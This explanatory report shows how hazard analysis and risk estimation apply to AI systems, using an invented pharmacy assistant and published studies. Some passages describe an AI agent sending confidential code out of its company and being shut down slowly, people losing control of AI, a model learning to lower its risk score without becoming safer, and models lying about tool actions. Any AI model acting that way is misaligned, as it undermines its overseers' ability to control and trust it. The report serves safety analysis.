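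The procedure has four steps. Analysts list the losses and hazards, map who controls what, look for control actions that would create a hazard, and then work out why anyone would take them. The pharmacy example below goes through all four steps, using invented details.

### Step 1: losses and hazards

The pharmacy already has its five losses. It now needs the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system and not of one component. Leveson and Thomas advise including in "the system" whatever its designers have some control over. The order is inside that boundary, and the customer's stairs are outside it. The team settles on four hazards:

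- An order's medicine or dose differs from what the prescriber currently intends.
- A legitimate order is still waiting when the customer's supply runs out.
- Someone with no right to know can see what a customer takes.
- An order for a medicine that people misuse has no valid prescription behind it.

"The assistant misreads an email" doesn't belong on this list because it is a cause. If the team listed it here, they might overlook the other ways a wrong dose could get into an order. "The pharmacy sends an unsafe order" doesn't belong either, because it leaves out what would make the order unsafe.

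The team can restate a hazard as a constraint that rules it out, such as "an order's dose must match what the prescriber currently intends". The team should also write a constraint for when that one fails, requiring that someone discover a wrong dose before the customer takes it.

### Step 2: who controls what

A *controller* is a person, organisation or program that directs something else. It acts on its beliefs about the thing it controls, which depend on the feedback it gets. (For a program, "beliefs" means the stored values that serve the same purpose.) Thomas (2024) illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and vibrated, and the sensors in its feet signalled a touchdown. The software recorded the lander as being on the ground and shut down the engines while it was still about 40 metres up.

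Engineers usually draw the controllers as boxes joined by arrows, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up. The pharmacy's diagram fits in a table:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Assistant | Sets its instructions; sets its permissions | Usage records, test results |
| Company | Pharmacist | Sets an hourly target | Approvals per hour |
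| Customer | Assistant | Requests an order; cancels an order | The assistant's replies |
| Assistant | Order system | Writes a draft | Past orders, notice that the draft is saved |
| Pharmacist | Order system | Approves a draft; rejects a draft | The draft, as the screen displays it |
| Order system | Customer's supply | Dispatches a parcel | Proof of delivery |

The last column already shows some problems. The pharmacist hears nothing about an order after she approves it, so she doesn't learn when an approval was wrong. The company measures how fast she works but not how often she is right. The clinic isn't in the table. When it withdraws a dose, it tells the customer, and the pharmacy finds out only if the customer passes the message on.

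### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An *unsafe control action* is one that creates a hazard by being given, withheld, mistimed or applied for the wrong duration. The team goes through these four possibilities for every control action in the table. For the pharmacist's approval, it might write:

| Problem | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Given | The pharmacist approves a draft when the clinic has withdrawn the dose in it |
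| Withheld | The pharmacist doesn't approve a correct draft when the customer has one day's epilepsy tablets left |
| Mistimed | The pharmacist approves a new dose before the clinic has answered her question about it |
| Wrong duration | The pharmacist leaves a standing approval for monthly repeats in force after the doctor has stopped the medicine |

A single click has no duration, so the last row would be empty if the pharmacy had no standing approvals.

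Each entry needs a context, the part that begins with "when", "before" or "after", because approving drafts is the pharmacist's job and is usually safe. Usage records are a good source of contexts. In the pharmacy's records, analysts found seven drafts with a dose from an old email, and customers who had to repeat a request three times or more. These led to the entries about the withdrawn dose and the epilepsy tablets. The records wouldn't have supplied the standing approval, because a doctor who stops a medicine doesn't tell the assistant, so a pharmacist who had seen it happen would have to mention it.

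### Step 4: why would it happen?

The team now takes one unsafe control action, the approval of a withdrawn dose, and looks for its *loss scenarios*, the circumstances that could cause it. Practitioners had complained that this step felt improvised compared with the one before, so *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) divides the search into four parts, depending on whether the problem is in the controller's decision, the feedback it received, the path its command took, or what it controls.

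The first step is to explain the pharmacist's decision. Suppose the screen did show that the dose was out of date, and she approved it anyway. Known human weaknesses can explain why a competent person would do that. For example, after a long run of correct drafts, a pharmacist who is behind her hourly target may approve the next one without checking it carefully.

Then the team supposes that the screen didn't show it, and uses the known weaknesses of the technology to explain why. The model treated the doctor's old line as part of the customer's request. The order system saved the result as an ordinary change of dose, with no source or date, and the screen displayed that record.

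The team might have missed the other two possibilities, because the pharmacist does nothing wrong in either. In one, she approves a correct draft. The customer then forwards another email, the assistant rewrites the draft with the old dose, and the order system carries her approval over to the new version. In the other, the order system dispatches the wrong dose without her approval, because somebody once set it to release any draft that has waited 24 hours so that customers wouldn't run out of medicine.

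Thomas recommends looking in each part for both causes that involve a failure and causes that don't. None of these four scenarios involves a failure, so the team should also consider some that do, such as a fault that stops the previous dose from loading on the screen.

Traced back to its first cause, the pharmacy's original scenario now begins with the company, which promises an insurer a launch date, puts off the trial of the approval screen, and goes live with a screen that leaves out the previous dose. The company also sets the hourly target that the pharmacist is behind on. The assistant then drafts the outdated dose, the pharmacist approves it, and the customer breaks her hip, as before.

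A *safety requirement* is a condition the system must meet so that a given scenario cannot run to its end. Two follow from this step:

1. When a draft changes a dose, the pharmacist must see the previous dose, and the source and date of the new one, before she can approve it.
2. The order system must dispatch only the exact version of an order that a pharmacist has approved, and must hold any order that nobody has approved.

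Testers can check both. Showing the previous dose won't help a pharmacist who is too rushed to read it, so the company would also have to address the target and the queue. The requirement for the order system comes entirely from the two scenarios in which the pharmacist made no mistake.

### Fault trees and bow-tie diagrams

A *fault tree* starts from the harm and works back. The pharmacy would write "a customer receives a double dose" at the top. Below that it would put the two events that must both happen, a wrong draft and a pharmacist who misses it. Below the wrong draft it would list alternative causes, such as an old email or a misread photograph. A tree like this is easy to follow, and an analyst who knows how likely each event is can combine the figures. This usually requires assuming that the events are independent, apart from direct links between them. The pharmacy's events aren't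 independent, because the pharmacist checks less carefully when wrong drafts become rarer. A tree with a fixed rate for her misses would therefore exaggerate the benefit of a more accurate assistant. Khlaaf's objection to FMEA applies here too, since software doesn't fail at random, and Leveson and Thomas say the same of people. A fault tree can also leave out a rule that nobody wrote. According to Thomas, the Mars lander's safety assessment used fault trees and a form of FMEA, and missed the absence of a software requirement, which contributed to the crash.

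A *bow-tie diagram* puts one event in the middle, such as "an order with the wrong dose leaves the pharmacy". Causes fan out to the left and consequences to the right, and the barriers that might stop each one are drawn across the lines. Leveson's slides for the systems-engineering society INCOSE describe it as a fault tree joined to an event tree, which works forward from an event to its possible outcomes. The right-hand side helps the pharmacy think about what it can still do after the parcel has gone, such as ringing every customer whose dose has changed. But the diagram can make protection look stronger than it is. If it shows "pharmacist checks dose", "pharmacist checks for interactions" and "pharmacist rings customer" as three barriers, one tired pharmacist could fail to do all three. The pharmacy might sensibly use STPA to find its scenarios and a bow-tie to explain the worst of them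 to its managers.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at much lower cost. They developed the method, so independent experiments are a better test of these claims.

### Three AI systems

Rismani and colleagues adapted STPA for AI and called the result *PHASE* (process-oriented hazard analysis for AI systems). For each of their three cases, they drew three separate boundaries, around stages such as preparing the data, building the model and using it, which gave nine control diagrams. The lead author did the analyses and checked the hazards against published research and with experts, and the co-authors reviewed them.

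The sepsis warning is a simple statistical model that a hospital in the Netherlands is developing, and clinicians don't yet act on its output. The lead author worked from a published paper and conversations with two experts. The analysis of its use on the ward found 12 unsafe control actions, including alarms so frequent that clinicians start to ignore them. The analysts had to draw the control diagram twice, once with the alarm as feedback that physicians may ignore, and once with the alarm system in effect controlling the physicians because the hospital requires them to act on it. The software is the same in both cases, so testing it could not show which diagram applies.

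For the insulin dispenser, the first diagram included the learning program that sets the dose, the pump, the glucose monitor and a patient who only receives insulin. The analysts used it to identify 17 unsafe control actions, nearly all involving too much or too little insulin. The researchers classed none of them as social or ethical. Another diagram added physicians and caregivers. The analysts then found that caregivers could misread the device's alerts, and that physicians could prescribe it for unsuitable patients or avoid it when it would help. In both cases, the analysts found problems only among the people and parts they had drawn.

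For the image generators, the researchers identified 22 unsafe control actions in the preparation of training data alone. Many came from poor coordination, such as the ethics team giving the product team its filtering requirements too late. The researchers also found that filters built on English words could influence how the language changes, an effect they believe nobody had described before.

Three kinds of cause recurred across the cases. First, feedback was missing between teams, as when developers trained a model on a dataset that other people had put together at another time. Second, users misunderstood what the system could do. Third, parts malfunctioned. Rismani and colleagues add a fourth kind, which they consider specific to AI. A system's abilities can change through retraining, an update or a new use faster than its safeguards do. For example, the pharmacy's model supplier might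 release a version that reads attachments the previous version ignored. The pharmacy's analysis would then be out of date, even though nobody there had changed anything.

For opaque models, Rismani and colleagues changed the first step by drawing the boundary around the work of building and using the model. Developers choose the data and the design but don't directly control what a model learns, so a boundary around the model alone would contain little that anyone can adjust. For general-purpose systems, the researchers also had to narrow the use being analyzed, because "use of the image generator" is too vague for anyone to say whether a given hazard can be controlled. They chose making and publishing one storyboard, where the artist's prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish can each stop a harmful image. The analysis therefore covers only storyboards, and someone would have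 to repeat it for advertisements or schoolbooks.

The same people wrote the guideline and analysed the three cases these findings come from. None of the systems in those cases was an AI agent. The pharmacy's assistant, which reads email and writes orders, is closer to an agent than any of them.

### The most capable models

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that the safety frameworks of companies building frontier models mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of finding hazards. Mylius tried STPA on a published sketch of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The sketch concerned an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might send confidential code outside it.

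Mylius followed one of 18 listed hazards and examined four unsafe control actions in detail. In one, the safeguards team is slow to shut the agent down after it tries to send code out. The reasons include pressure to finish important research, security staff without the authority to insist, and a mistaken belief that closer monitoring would be enough. Another starts with an ordinary software bug in a reset command, and the bug matters because nothing confirms that the reset has worked. Mylius sorts the causes into human, organisational, operational, technical and feedback factors, and concludes that a safety case covering them would give more assurance than the sketch did.

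The comparison is lenient because, as Mylius acknowledges, the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, and another systematic method might have found the same causes. Still, a technical argument can easily leave out the organisational causes. For example, even if it shows that a monitor will raise the alarm, a manager can still decide to ignore the alarm.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to the worry that people could lose the ability to direct or stop an AI system. STAMP is the theory of accidents on which STPA is based. The paper's main product is a table of prompts for analysts at the fourth step of STPA. The table groups the prompts by the part of the control loop where the problem starts: the rules the human controller follows, the controller's understanding of the AI, the system that contains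 the AI, and the channels that carry commands and feedback.

Several of the prompts apply to ordinary systems. An organisation may relax a rule after a period without incidents that was due more to luck than to safety. The people in charge may overestimate the AI and rely on it for something it can't do, or fail to notice that it now receives inputs unlike those in its tests. They may also depend on it too heavily to switch it off. If the pharmacy's assistant came to handle most of the orders, managers would find it hard to suspend the assistant after one wrong dose, so the pharmacy should decide in advance who can suspend it and how to fill orders without it.

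Barrett and colleagues considered only human controllers in charge of a single system already in operation, and left out higher management, hostile people and groups of AI agents. They tried the table on an invented case, in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chats. Many of the prompts applied, which suggests that the table is usable. They didn't compare it with another method, so nobody yet knows whether analysts find more with it than without it.

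### Labour and expertise

PHASE's lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the three image-generator analyses, not counting the earlier interviews and workshop. A larger trial at Google, which Mylius cites, took two engineers five months of part-time work. They analysed the reliability of Google's services and found defects. Knowing about these defects earlier would probably have let them prevent at least four major incidents, but this is a judgement in hindsight, and the report was co-written by Thomas, who helped develop STPA.

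The work grows quickly. The pharmacy's small table contains nine control actions with four possibilities to check for each, which makes 36 questions. Suppose 25 of them yield an unsafe control action. The PHASE guideline says that analysts can usually find at least two to five loss scenarios for each, so the pharmacy would have 50 to 125 scenarios to examine, and perhaps more. Every unsafe control action is linked to a hazard and every hazard to a loss, so the team could begin with the actions that could lead to an injury. Mylius suggests narrowing the work at the third step, since the team needs the full control diagram in any case.

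Thomas recommends a core team from several disciplines with basic training in STPA, an expert to guide them, and specialists they can consult, who needn't know the method. On one real project, the specialists took less than 15 minutes to suggest reasons for a controller's decision. The stricter version of the fourth step takes longer to teach, and Thomas isn't sure whether it also takes longer to carry out. Mylius thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA within a few weeks. A pharmacy is unlikely to employ someone with that background, so it would have to hire one or have its own staff work through the PHASE guideline, which includes templates and a worked example. Mylius also expects language models to do some of the work, because the procedure breaks it into small, well-defined tasks.

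### When to stop, and what a finished analysis can miss

An analyst could keep asking "why?" about a scenario indefinitely, so a practical stopping point is a cause that someone inside the system's boundary can change. The pharmacy can ask why its launch didn't depend on the trial of the approval screen, and act on the answer. It gains little by asking why the insurer wanted the assistant in March, because the insurer is outside that boundary.

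Thomas gives analysts a clearer stopping point than brainstorming, which tends to end when people run out of ideas or time. The whole analysis is finished when the team has considered every unsafe control action under all four headings (decision, feedback, command path and controlled process), with and without a failure. A reviewer who wasn't there can see which combinations are missing.

But a table with no gaps can still leave out things that can go wrong, because the four headings cover only the control actions in the diagram. The pharmacy's diagram has no place for a customer's own AI agent that orders tablets for her, so the team won't find out what happens when one does, however carefully it works through the later steps. The team will also miss scenarios that lead to a loss nobody listed. Even under the right heading, someone has to think of the cause. If nobody who knows the order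 system joins the discussion, the team will probably never hear about the 24-hour release.

Barrett and colleagues state that no hazard analysis, including STPA, can guarantee to find every hazard. Thomas reports that in every project that tried the stricter procedure, it uncovered critical scenarios that people had previously overlooked. This is encouraging, but the people who overlooked those scenarios may well have thought their own lists were finished. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts, chosen for their differences, work separately and then compare lists. If two careful teams produce lists with little in common, there is probably a good deal that neither has found.

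## How likely is each scenario?

The pharmacy now has more scenarios than it can deal with at once, so it needs a rough estimate of how often each would happen. When a scenario involves an error getting past several safeguards, engineers often estimate its frequency with an *event tree*. The tree starts with one event, such as a wrong draft, and splits at each safeguard according to whether that safeguard works. Analysts give each branch a probability and multiply the probabilities along each path.

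Suppose the pharmacy has grown, and its assistant now writes 200,000 drafts a month. One in 2,000 has a wrong dose, which makes 100 a month. Software that compares each draft with the patient's record misses 10 per cent of these, so 10 reach the pharmacist. She misses 20 per cent of those, so 2 wrong doses a month reach customers. (All the pharmacy's numbers in this section are invented.)

Now suppose that half of the wrong doses come from a mistake in the patient's record. The software compares the draft with the record and finds that they match. The pharmacist trusts the same record, so she approves the draft.

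| Stage | All 100 come from misread emails | 50 come from misread emails | 50 come from a faulty record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Left after the software's check | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Left after the pharmacist's check | 2 | 1 | 50 |

With faulty records, about 51 wrong doses a month reach customers instead of 2.

### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the two miss rates can give the wrong answer even if both are accurate. It assumes that the pharmacist is no more likely to miss an error that got past the software than any other error, which is false when both checks rely on the same incorrect record. The pharmacy would not have detected this if it measured the rates by planting errors in drafts for patients whose records were right.

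The mistake also leads to poor decisions. A pharmacy that believed the figure of 2 might train its pharmacists until they missed only 10 per cent, which would cut the real total from 51 to 50.5. A third check against the same record would help about as little. Asking clinics to confirm doses would be slower, but it could catch the errors that matter most.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that most current models of AI risk assume their inputs are independent, and that this assumption is "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so several steps of an attack become easier together. Measuring every link is impractical, because a risk model with five inputs has 10 pairs and one with ten inputs has 45.

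*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) borrows tools for this from finance and engineering. One is the copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions so that a model can account for bad outcomes happening together. The pharmacy can more simply make "is the record right?" the first branch of the tree and use one miss rate for when the record is right and another for when it is wrong.

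### What a clean record proves

An event tree needs a rate for its first event, and for many failures the pharmacy has never seen one. Suppose that in a million conversations, the assistant has never told one customer what another takes. If each conversation has a probability *p* of this failure, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent conversations is

> (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. The pharmacy can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 3/*n*, which is 3 in a million. At that rate, the next 100 million conversations would contain 300 failures. The true number could also be zero, and the pharmacy can't tell which from its clean record.

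The bound holds only if the million conversations resemble future ones and somebody would have noticed a failure. If the AI judge reading them catches 90 per cent of failures, the bound rises to about 3.3/*n*. A thousand conversations that all depend on one clinic's records provide much less evidence than a thousand unrelated ones.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The pharmacy would need 30 million conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that replaying old conversations with a new model has the same limit.

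Asking each question once also gives weak evidence, because a model's answers vary. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

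### Forecasting failures that tests haven't produced

This variation makes it possible to learn from a test in which nothing goes wrong. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close each prompt comes to causing a failure by its *elicitation probability*, the chance that an answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. Much of the danger usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities.

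Some of these probabilities are too small to measure by asking the model the same question repeatedly. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so an analyst who can see those numbers can calculate the chance of one particular harmful reply. This calculation leaves out replies that give the same information in other words, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with repeated sampling.

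The forecasting method starts with the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. It converts each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and plots the score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, suggests that these points will often lie near a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

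On such a line, −log *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example, it halves:

| Number of prompts | −log p for the riskiest prompt | Chance that it causes the failure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 | Forecast |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably see no failure. Yet the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts will cause a failure about one time in seven.

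Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result from 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72 per cent, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. Even with a tenfold error, a developer could distinguish a failure likely to happen every day from one likely once a year.

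The conditions were favourable for forecasting. The larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas a popular assistant may receive billions of prompts. The test prompts also came from the same source as the prompts in the forecast.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later found a serious weakness in this method. They applied it to prompts that users had sent to chatbots and that were labeled "toxic", and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

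A forecast can be too low because the sample lacks a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one email in 5,000 comes from a clinic that puts old messages above new ones. A sample of 1,000 emails would probably include none from that clinic, so a line fitted to the sample would describe only the other clinics' emails. The pharmacy would do better to look for unusual clinics than to refine the line.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In an artificial test where a model had to keep a password secret, retraining cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version cut the error by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. They trained only fairly small models, and they warn that a model could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

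Fitting a curve to a few extreme results is also easy to get wrong. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) identifies three statistical mistakes, each of which would have produced a publishable false finding in an ordinary test. One is trying several cut-offs for "extreme" and keeping the one that gives a striking result.

### Testing risky cases more often

Another approach is to test risky cases far more often than they occur in real use, then correct the results for the difference. Suppose forwarded email threads make up 1 per cent of the pharmacy's conversations, but the pharmacy includes 5,000 of them in a test of 10,000 conversations. The assistant gets the dose wrong in 50 of the threads and in none of the other 5,000 conversations.

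The raw failure rate of 50 in 10,000 is much too high because threads are 50 times as common in the test as in real use. The pharmacy therefore counts each failure in a thread as one-fiftieth of a failure. That gives 1 in 10,000, which is what you get if 1 per cent of conversations are threads and 1 per cent of those fail. A random sample of the same size would have contained about one failure, too few to learn much from.

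With this correction, a single failure in an ordinary conversation would count as almost two, because ordinary conversations are about half as common in the test as in real use. That one failure would nearly triple the estimate, so the method works best when the pharmacy already knows where most failures occur.

Angell and colleagues oversample harmful answers instead of risky questions. They adjust a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect the unsafe version's answers, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than with ordinary sampling. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which a pharmacy that rents a model from a supplier usually won't have.

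They also found that rewording a question without trying to trick the model could greatly change the risk. A question about spreading xenophobia had about a 1 in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, while the riskiest of 25 rewordings had a 19 per cent chance. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when thousands of customers ask the same thing in their own words.

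Eshra and colleagues search for rare failures in steps, without needing access to the model's internals. A tester might start with random prompts, keep the 10% that produce the worst answers, create variations on them, and again keep the worst 10%. After three rounds, the remaining prompts produce behaviour that only about 1 in 1,000 of the original prompts would. But they generate their prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The method is better suited to comparing two models than to predicting how often customers will see a failure.

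### Estimates without a record

Some scenarios have never happened, and nobody can safely stage them. *Probabilistic risk assessment* traces the sequences of events that could lead to such a scenario and estimates how likely and harmful each sequence is. A 1975 study of American nuclear reactors was the first to use event trees and fault trees this way on a large scale.

Engineers can combine the known failure rates of a power station's generators, transformers and breakers. As Khlaaf points out, software has no such rates. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) add that a neural network doesn't divide neatly into parts and may fail in ways nobody has anticipated. They therefore ask assessors to estimate likelihood in broad bands, such as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind each band.

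The estimates often come from *expert elicitation*, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities. Specialists have more evidence in some fields than in others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of incident data, while experts on biological attacks must reason about events that haven't occurred.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published one of the most detailed examples. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, such as ransomware against small firms, and calculated the yearly damage from each:

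> damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers without AI. For the ransomware scenario, nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had AI systems of various abilities. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two limits. The experts discussed their reasons and then estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. A computer drew thousands of combinations from their answers to produce a range for the total.

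The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers. One gave a figure that was a third of the estimate for attackers without AI, perhaps because they had overlooked that estimate. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Such differences grow when analysts multiply the factors. If each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, their product could be up to 81 times too high or too low.

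Experts' time is expensive, so for the other eight scenarios Murray and colleagues used a language model told to answer as five different specialists. When they tried both methods on the ransomware scenario, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in risk, in places more than ten times larger. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, perhaps only because they were too similar. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

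Combining the estimates for separate risks also requires knowing how far the risks share causes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. "Catastrophic" means, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. If each of the 18 risks had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if the risks were independent, but only 10 per cent if they all depended on the same event.

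*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends treating an expert's estimate as a degree of belief and updating it as results arrive. Suppose an expert thinks that pharmacists miss 20 per cent of wrong doses, and the pharmacy gives this estimate the same weight as a test with 2 misses in 10. The pharmacy then plants 40 wrong doses, and the pharmacists miss 20. The combined estimate is 22 misses in 50, or 44 per cent. Perrier suggests that organisations without an expert's estimate could start with data from a similar process, such as errors in copying paper prescriptions, and allow for a small chance of much worse failures.

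### Do such numbers inform or mislead?

Some participants in a workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that the available data justify building detailed risk models. They worried that added detail would make estimates seem more accurate than they are. If a kind of catastrophe has never happened, nobody can check forecasts of it against past cases. Most models also cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so their estimates of total risk are probably too low.

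Supporters reply that people have to make these decisions anyway. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Murray and colleagues argue that when experts publish specific numbers, others can see exactly where they disagree.

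Murray and colleagues' own results support both sides. In two of the nine scenarios, attackers with the AI of late 2025 appeared to do less damage than attackers without it. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts, whose ranges were narrower than those for attackers without AI, which lowered the average. Someone who read only the totals could have concluded that AI protects companies from those attacks. But anyone could trace the odd result to its cause, which would have been much harder with a "medium risk" rating in a coloured matrix.

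The numbers are more reliable for comparing options than for showing that a system is safe. In the pharmacy's event tree, if 1 per cent of wrong doses came from faulty records, about 3 wrong doses a month would reach customers. The total would be about 12 at 10 per cent and 51 at 50 per cent. Even if the pharmacy doesn't trust any of these totals, it can see from the range that it should find out how often its records are wrong. It would be much less justified in telling a regulator that only 3 customers a month will get a wrong dose.

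### Attackers who adapt

Past frequencies are a particularly poor guide to attacks, because attackers change their methods in response to what works. Murray and colleagues give the example of Clop, a ransomware group that was once known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' data but now increasingly just steals it. Defenders change too, and the risk models in the study don't cover their response in detail. Jones and colleagues likewise assume in their forecasts that people who misuse a model don't adjust their prompts to it.

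For an attack on the pharmacy, the number of past attempts matters less than the number an attacker would need to succeed. Suppose one planted instruction in 1,000 gets past the assistant. An attacker who sends 3,000 different instructions has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, by the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* bound. An attacker who learns from each failure would need fewer. If the pharmacy blocked each sender after 10 suspicious emails, an attacker with one address would have about a 1 per cent chance of success. An attacker with 300 addresses could still send all 3,000.

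## Can past use be replayed to predict how a new system will fail?

A company replacing an AI system can rerun recorded situations with the new version and count how often it fails. Makers of self-driving cars have done this for years. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes two methods used by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Engineers could rerun a whole recorded drive in simulation with new software. They could also send out a car running the new software with a person ready to take over, and simulate only what would have happened after each takeover. The second method was slower, but Waymo considered it more believable because the new software drove most of the route on real roads.

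### Replays of the road

In the 2021 Waymo study *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, which gave 91 simulations. In 52, the software replaced the driver who had caused the conflict, and no crash followed. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to react. It avoided 82 per cent of those crashes and made another 10 per cent less severe. In the remaining 8 per cent, another vehicle hit the Waymo vehicle from behind, much as in the original crash.

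The perfect score in the first group is less impressive than it sounds. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) explains that the software avoided those crashes by obeying speed limits, stopping at red lights and giving way, and a program that never speeds won't repeat a speeding driver's crash. The sample also contained only crashes that human drivers had been in. A driverless car that stops for no reason on a fast road could cause a kind of crash not found in Chandler's records.

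Waymo now uses replays as one part of its decision to release new software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) says that the company uses real and simulated collisions and near misses to predict collisions per million miles, then compares the result with human drivers. It weighs this with eleven other criteria, releases the software gradually, and checks whether the cars perform as predicted. But Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that no amount of simulation can reproduce the range of situations that a car meets when it drives without a human driver.

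A recording of a drive shows only what the cameras saw from the original route. Waymo (2026) reports that reconstructed scenes break down when the new software steers too far from that route. The company now uses a model to generate the missing views. The model can also generate scenes that Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado. But a generated view could leave out a hazard. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that simulated failures that never happen on the road may be tolerable, but a hazard that the simulation misses can be catastrophic.

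Recorded conversations have the same gap. The pharmacy's records show how a customer replied to the old assistant, but not how she would have replied to a new one.

### Deployment simulation in five steps

OpenAI published a method for replaying conversations in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call it *deployment simulation*. If the pharmacy wanted to move its assistant to a newer model, it would go through these steps:

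1. **Sample.** Pick customers' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** Have the new model write the next reply, without sending it to anyone.
3. **Look for new failures.** Have an AI judge search the replies for misbehaviour that isn't on the pharmacy's list.
4. **Forecast.** Add any new kinds of failure to the list, fix the judge's instructions for each kind, and count. If 12 replies in 100,000 use an outdated dose, the forecast is 12 in 100,000.
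5. **Check.** After release, run the same judge with the same instructions on real conversations. See whether the forecast missed a kind of failure, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the numbers were.

The last step is unusual. A forecast that a model will fail 12 times in 100,000 can be wrong if the model fails at a different rate in real use. A test score doesn't predict that rate, so a model that fails 5 per cent of a set of hard test questions might fail far more or less often in real use without making the score wrong.

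Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with four successive releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in the versions that reason before they answer. The researchers used conversations with each model to forecast how the next would behave, which gave three sets of forecasts. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine were signs of misalignment, such as lying about what a tool did. The nine misalignment categories refine those in an earlier account of testing with real conversations, which three of the researchers published in December 2025.

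Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were made blind. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team reconstructed the other two sets of forecasts, which were not for GPT-5.4, when the outcomes were already available.

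### How good were the forecasts?

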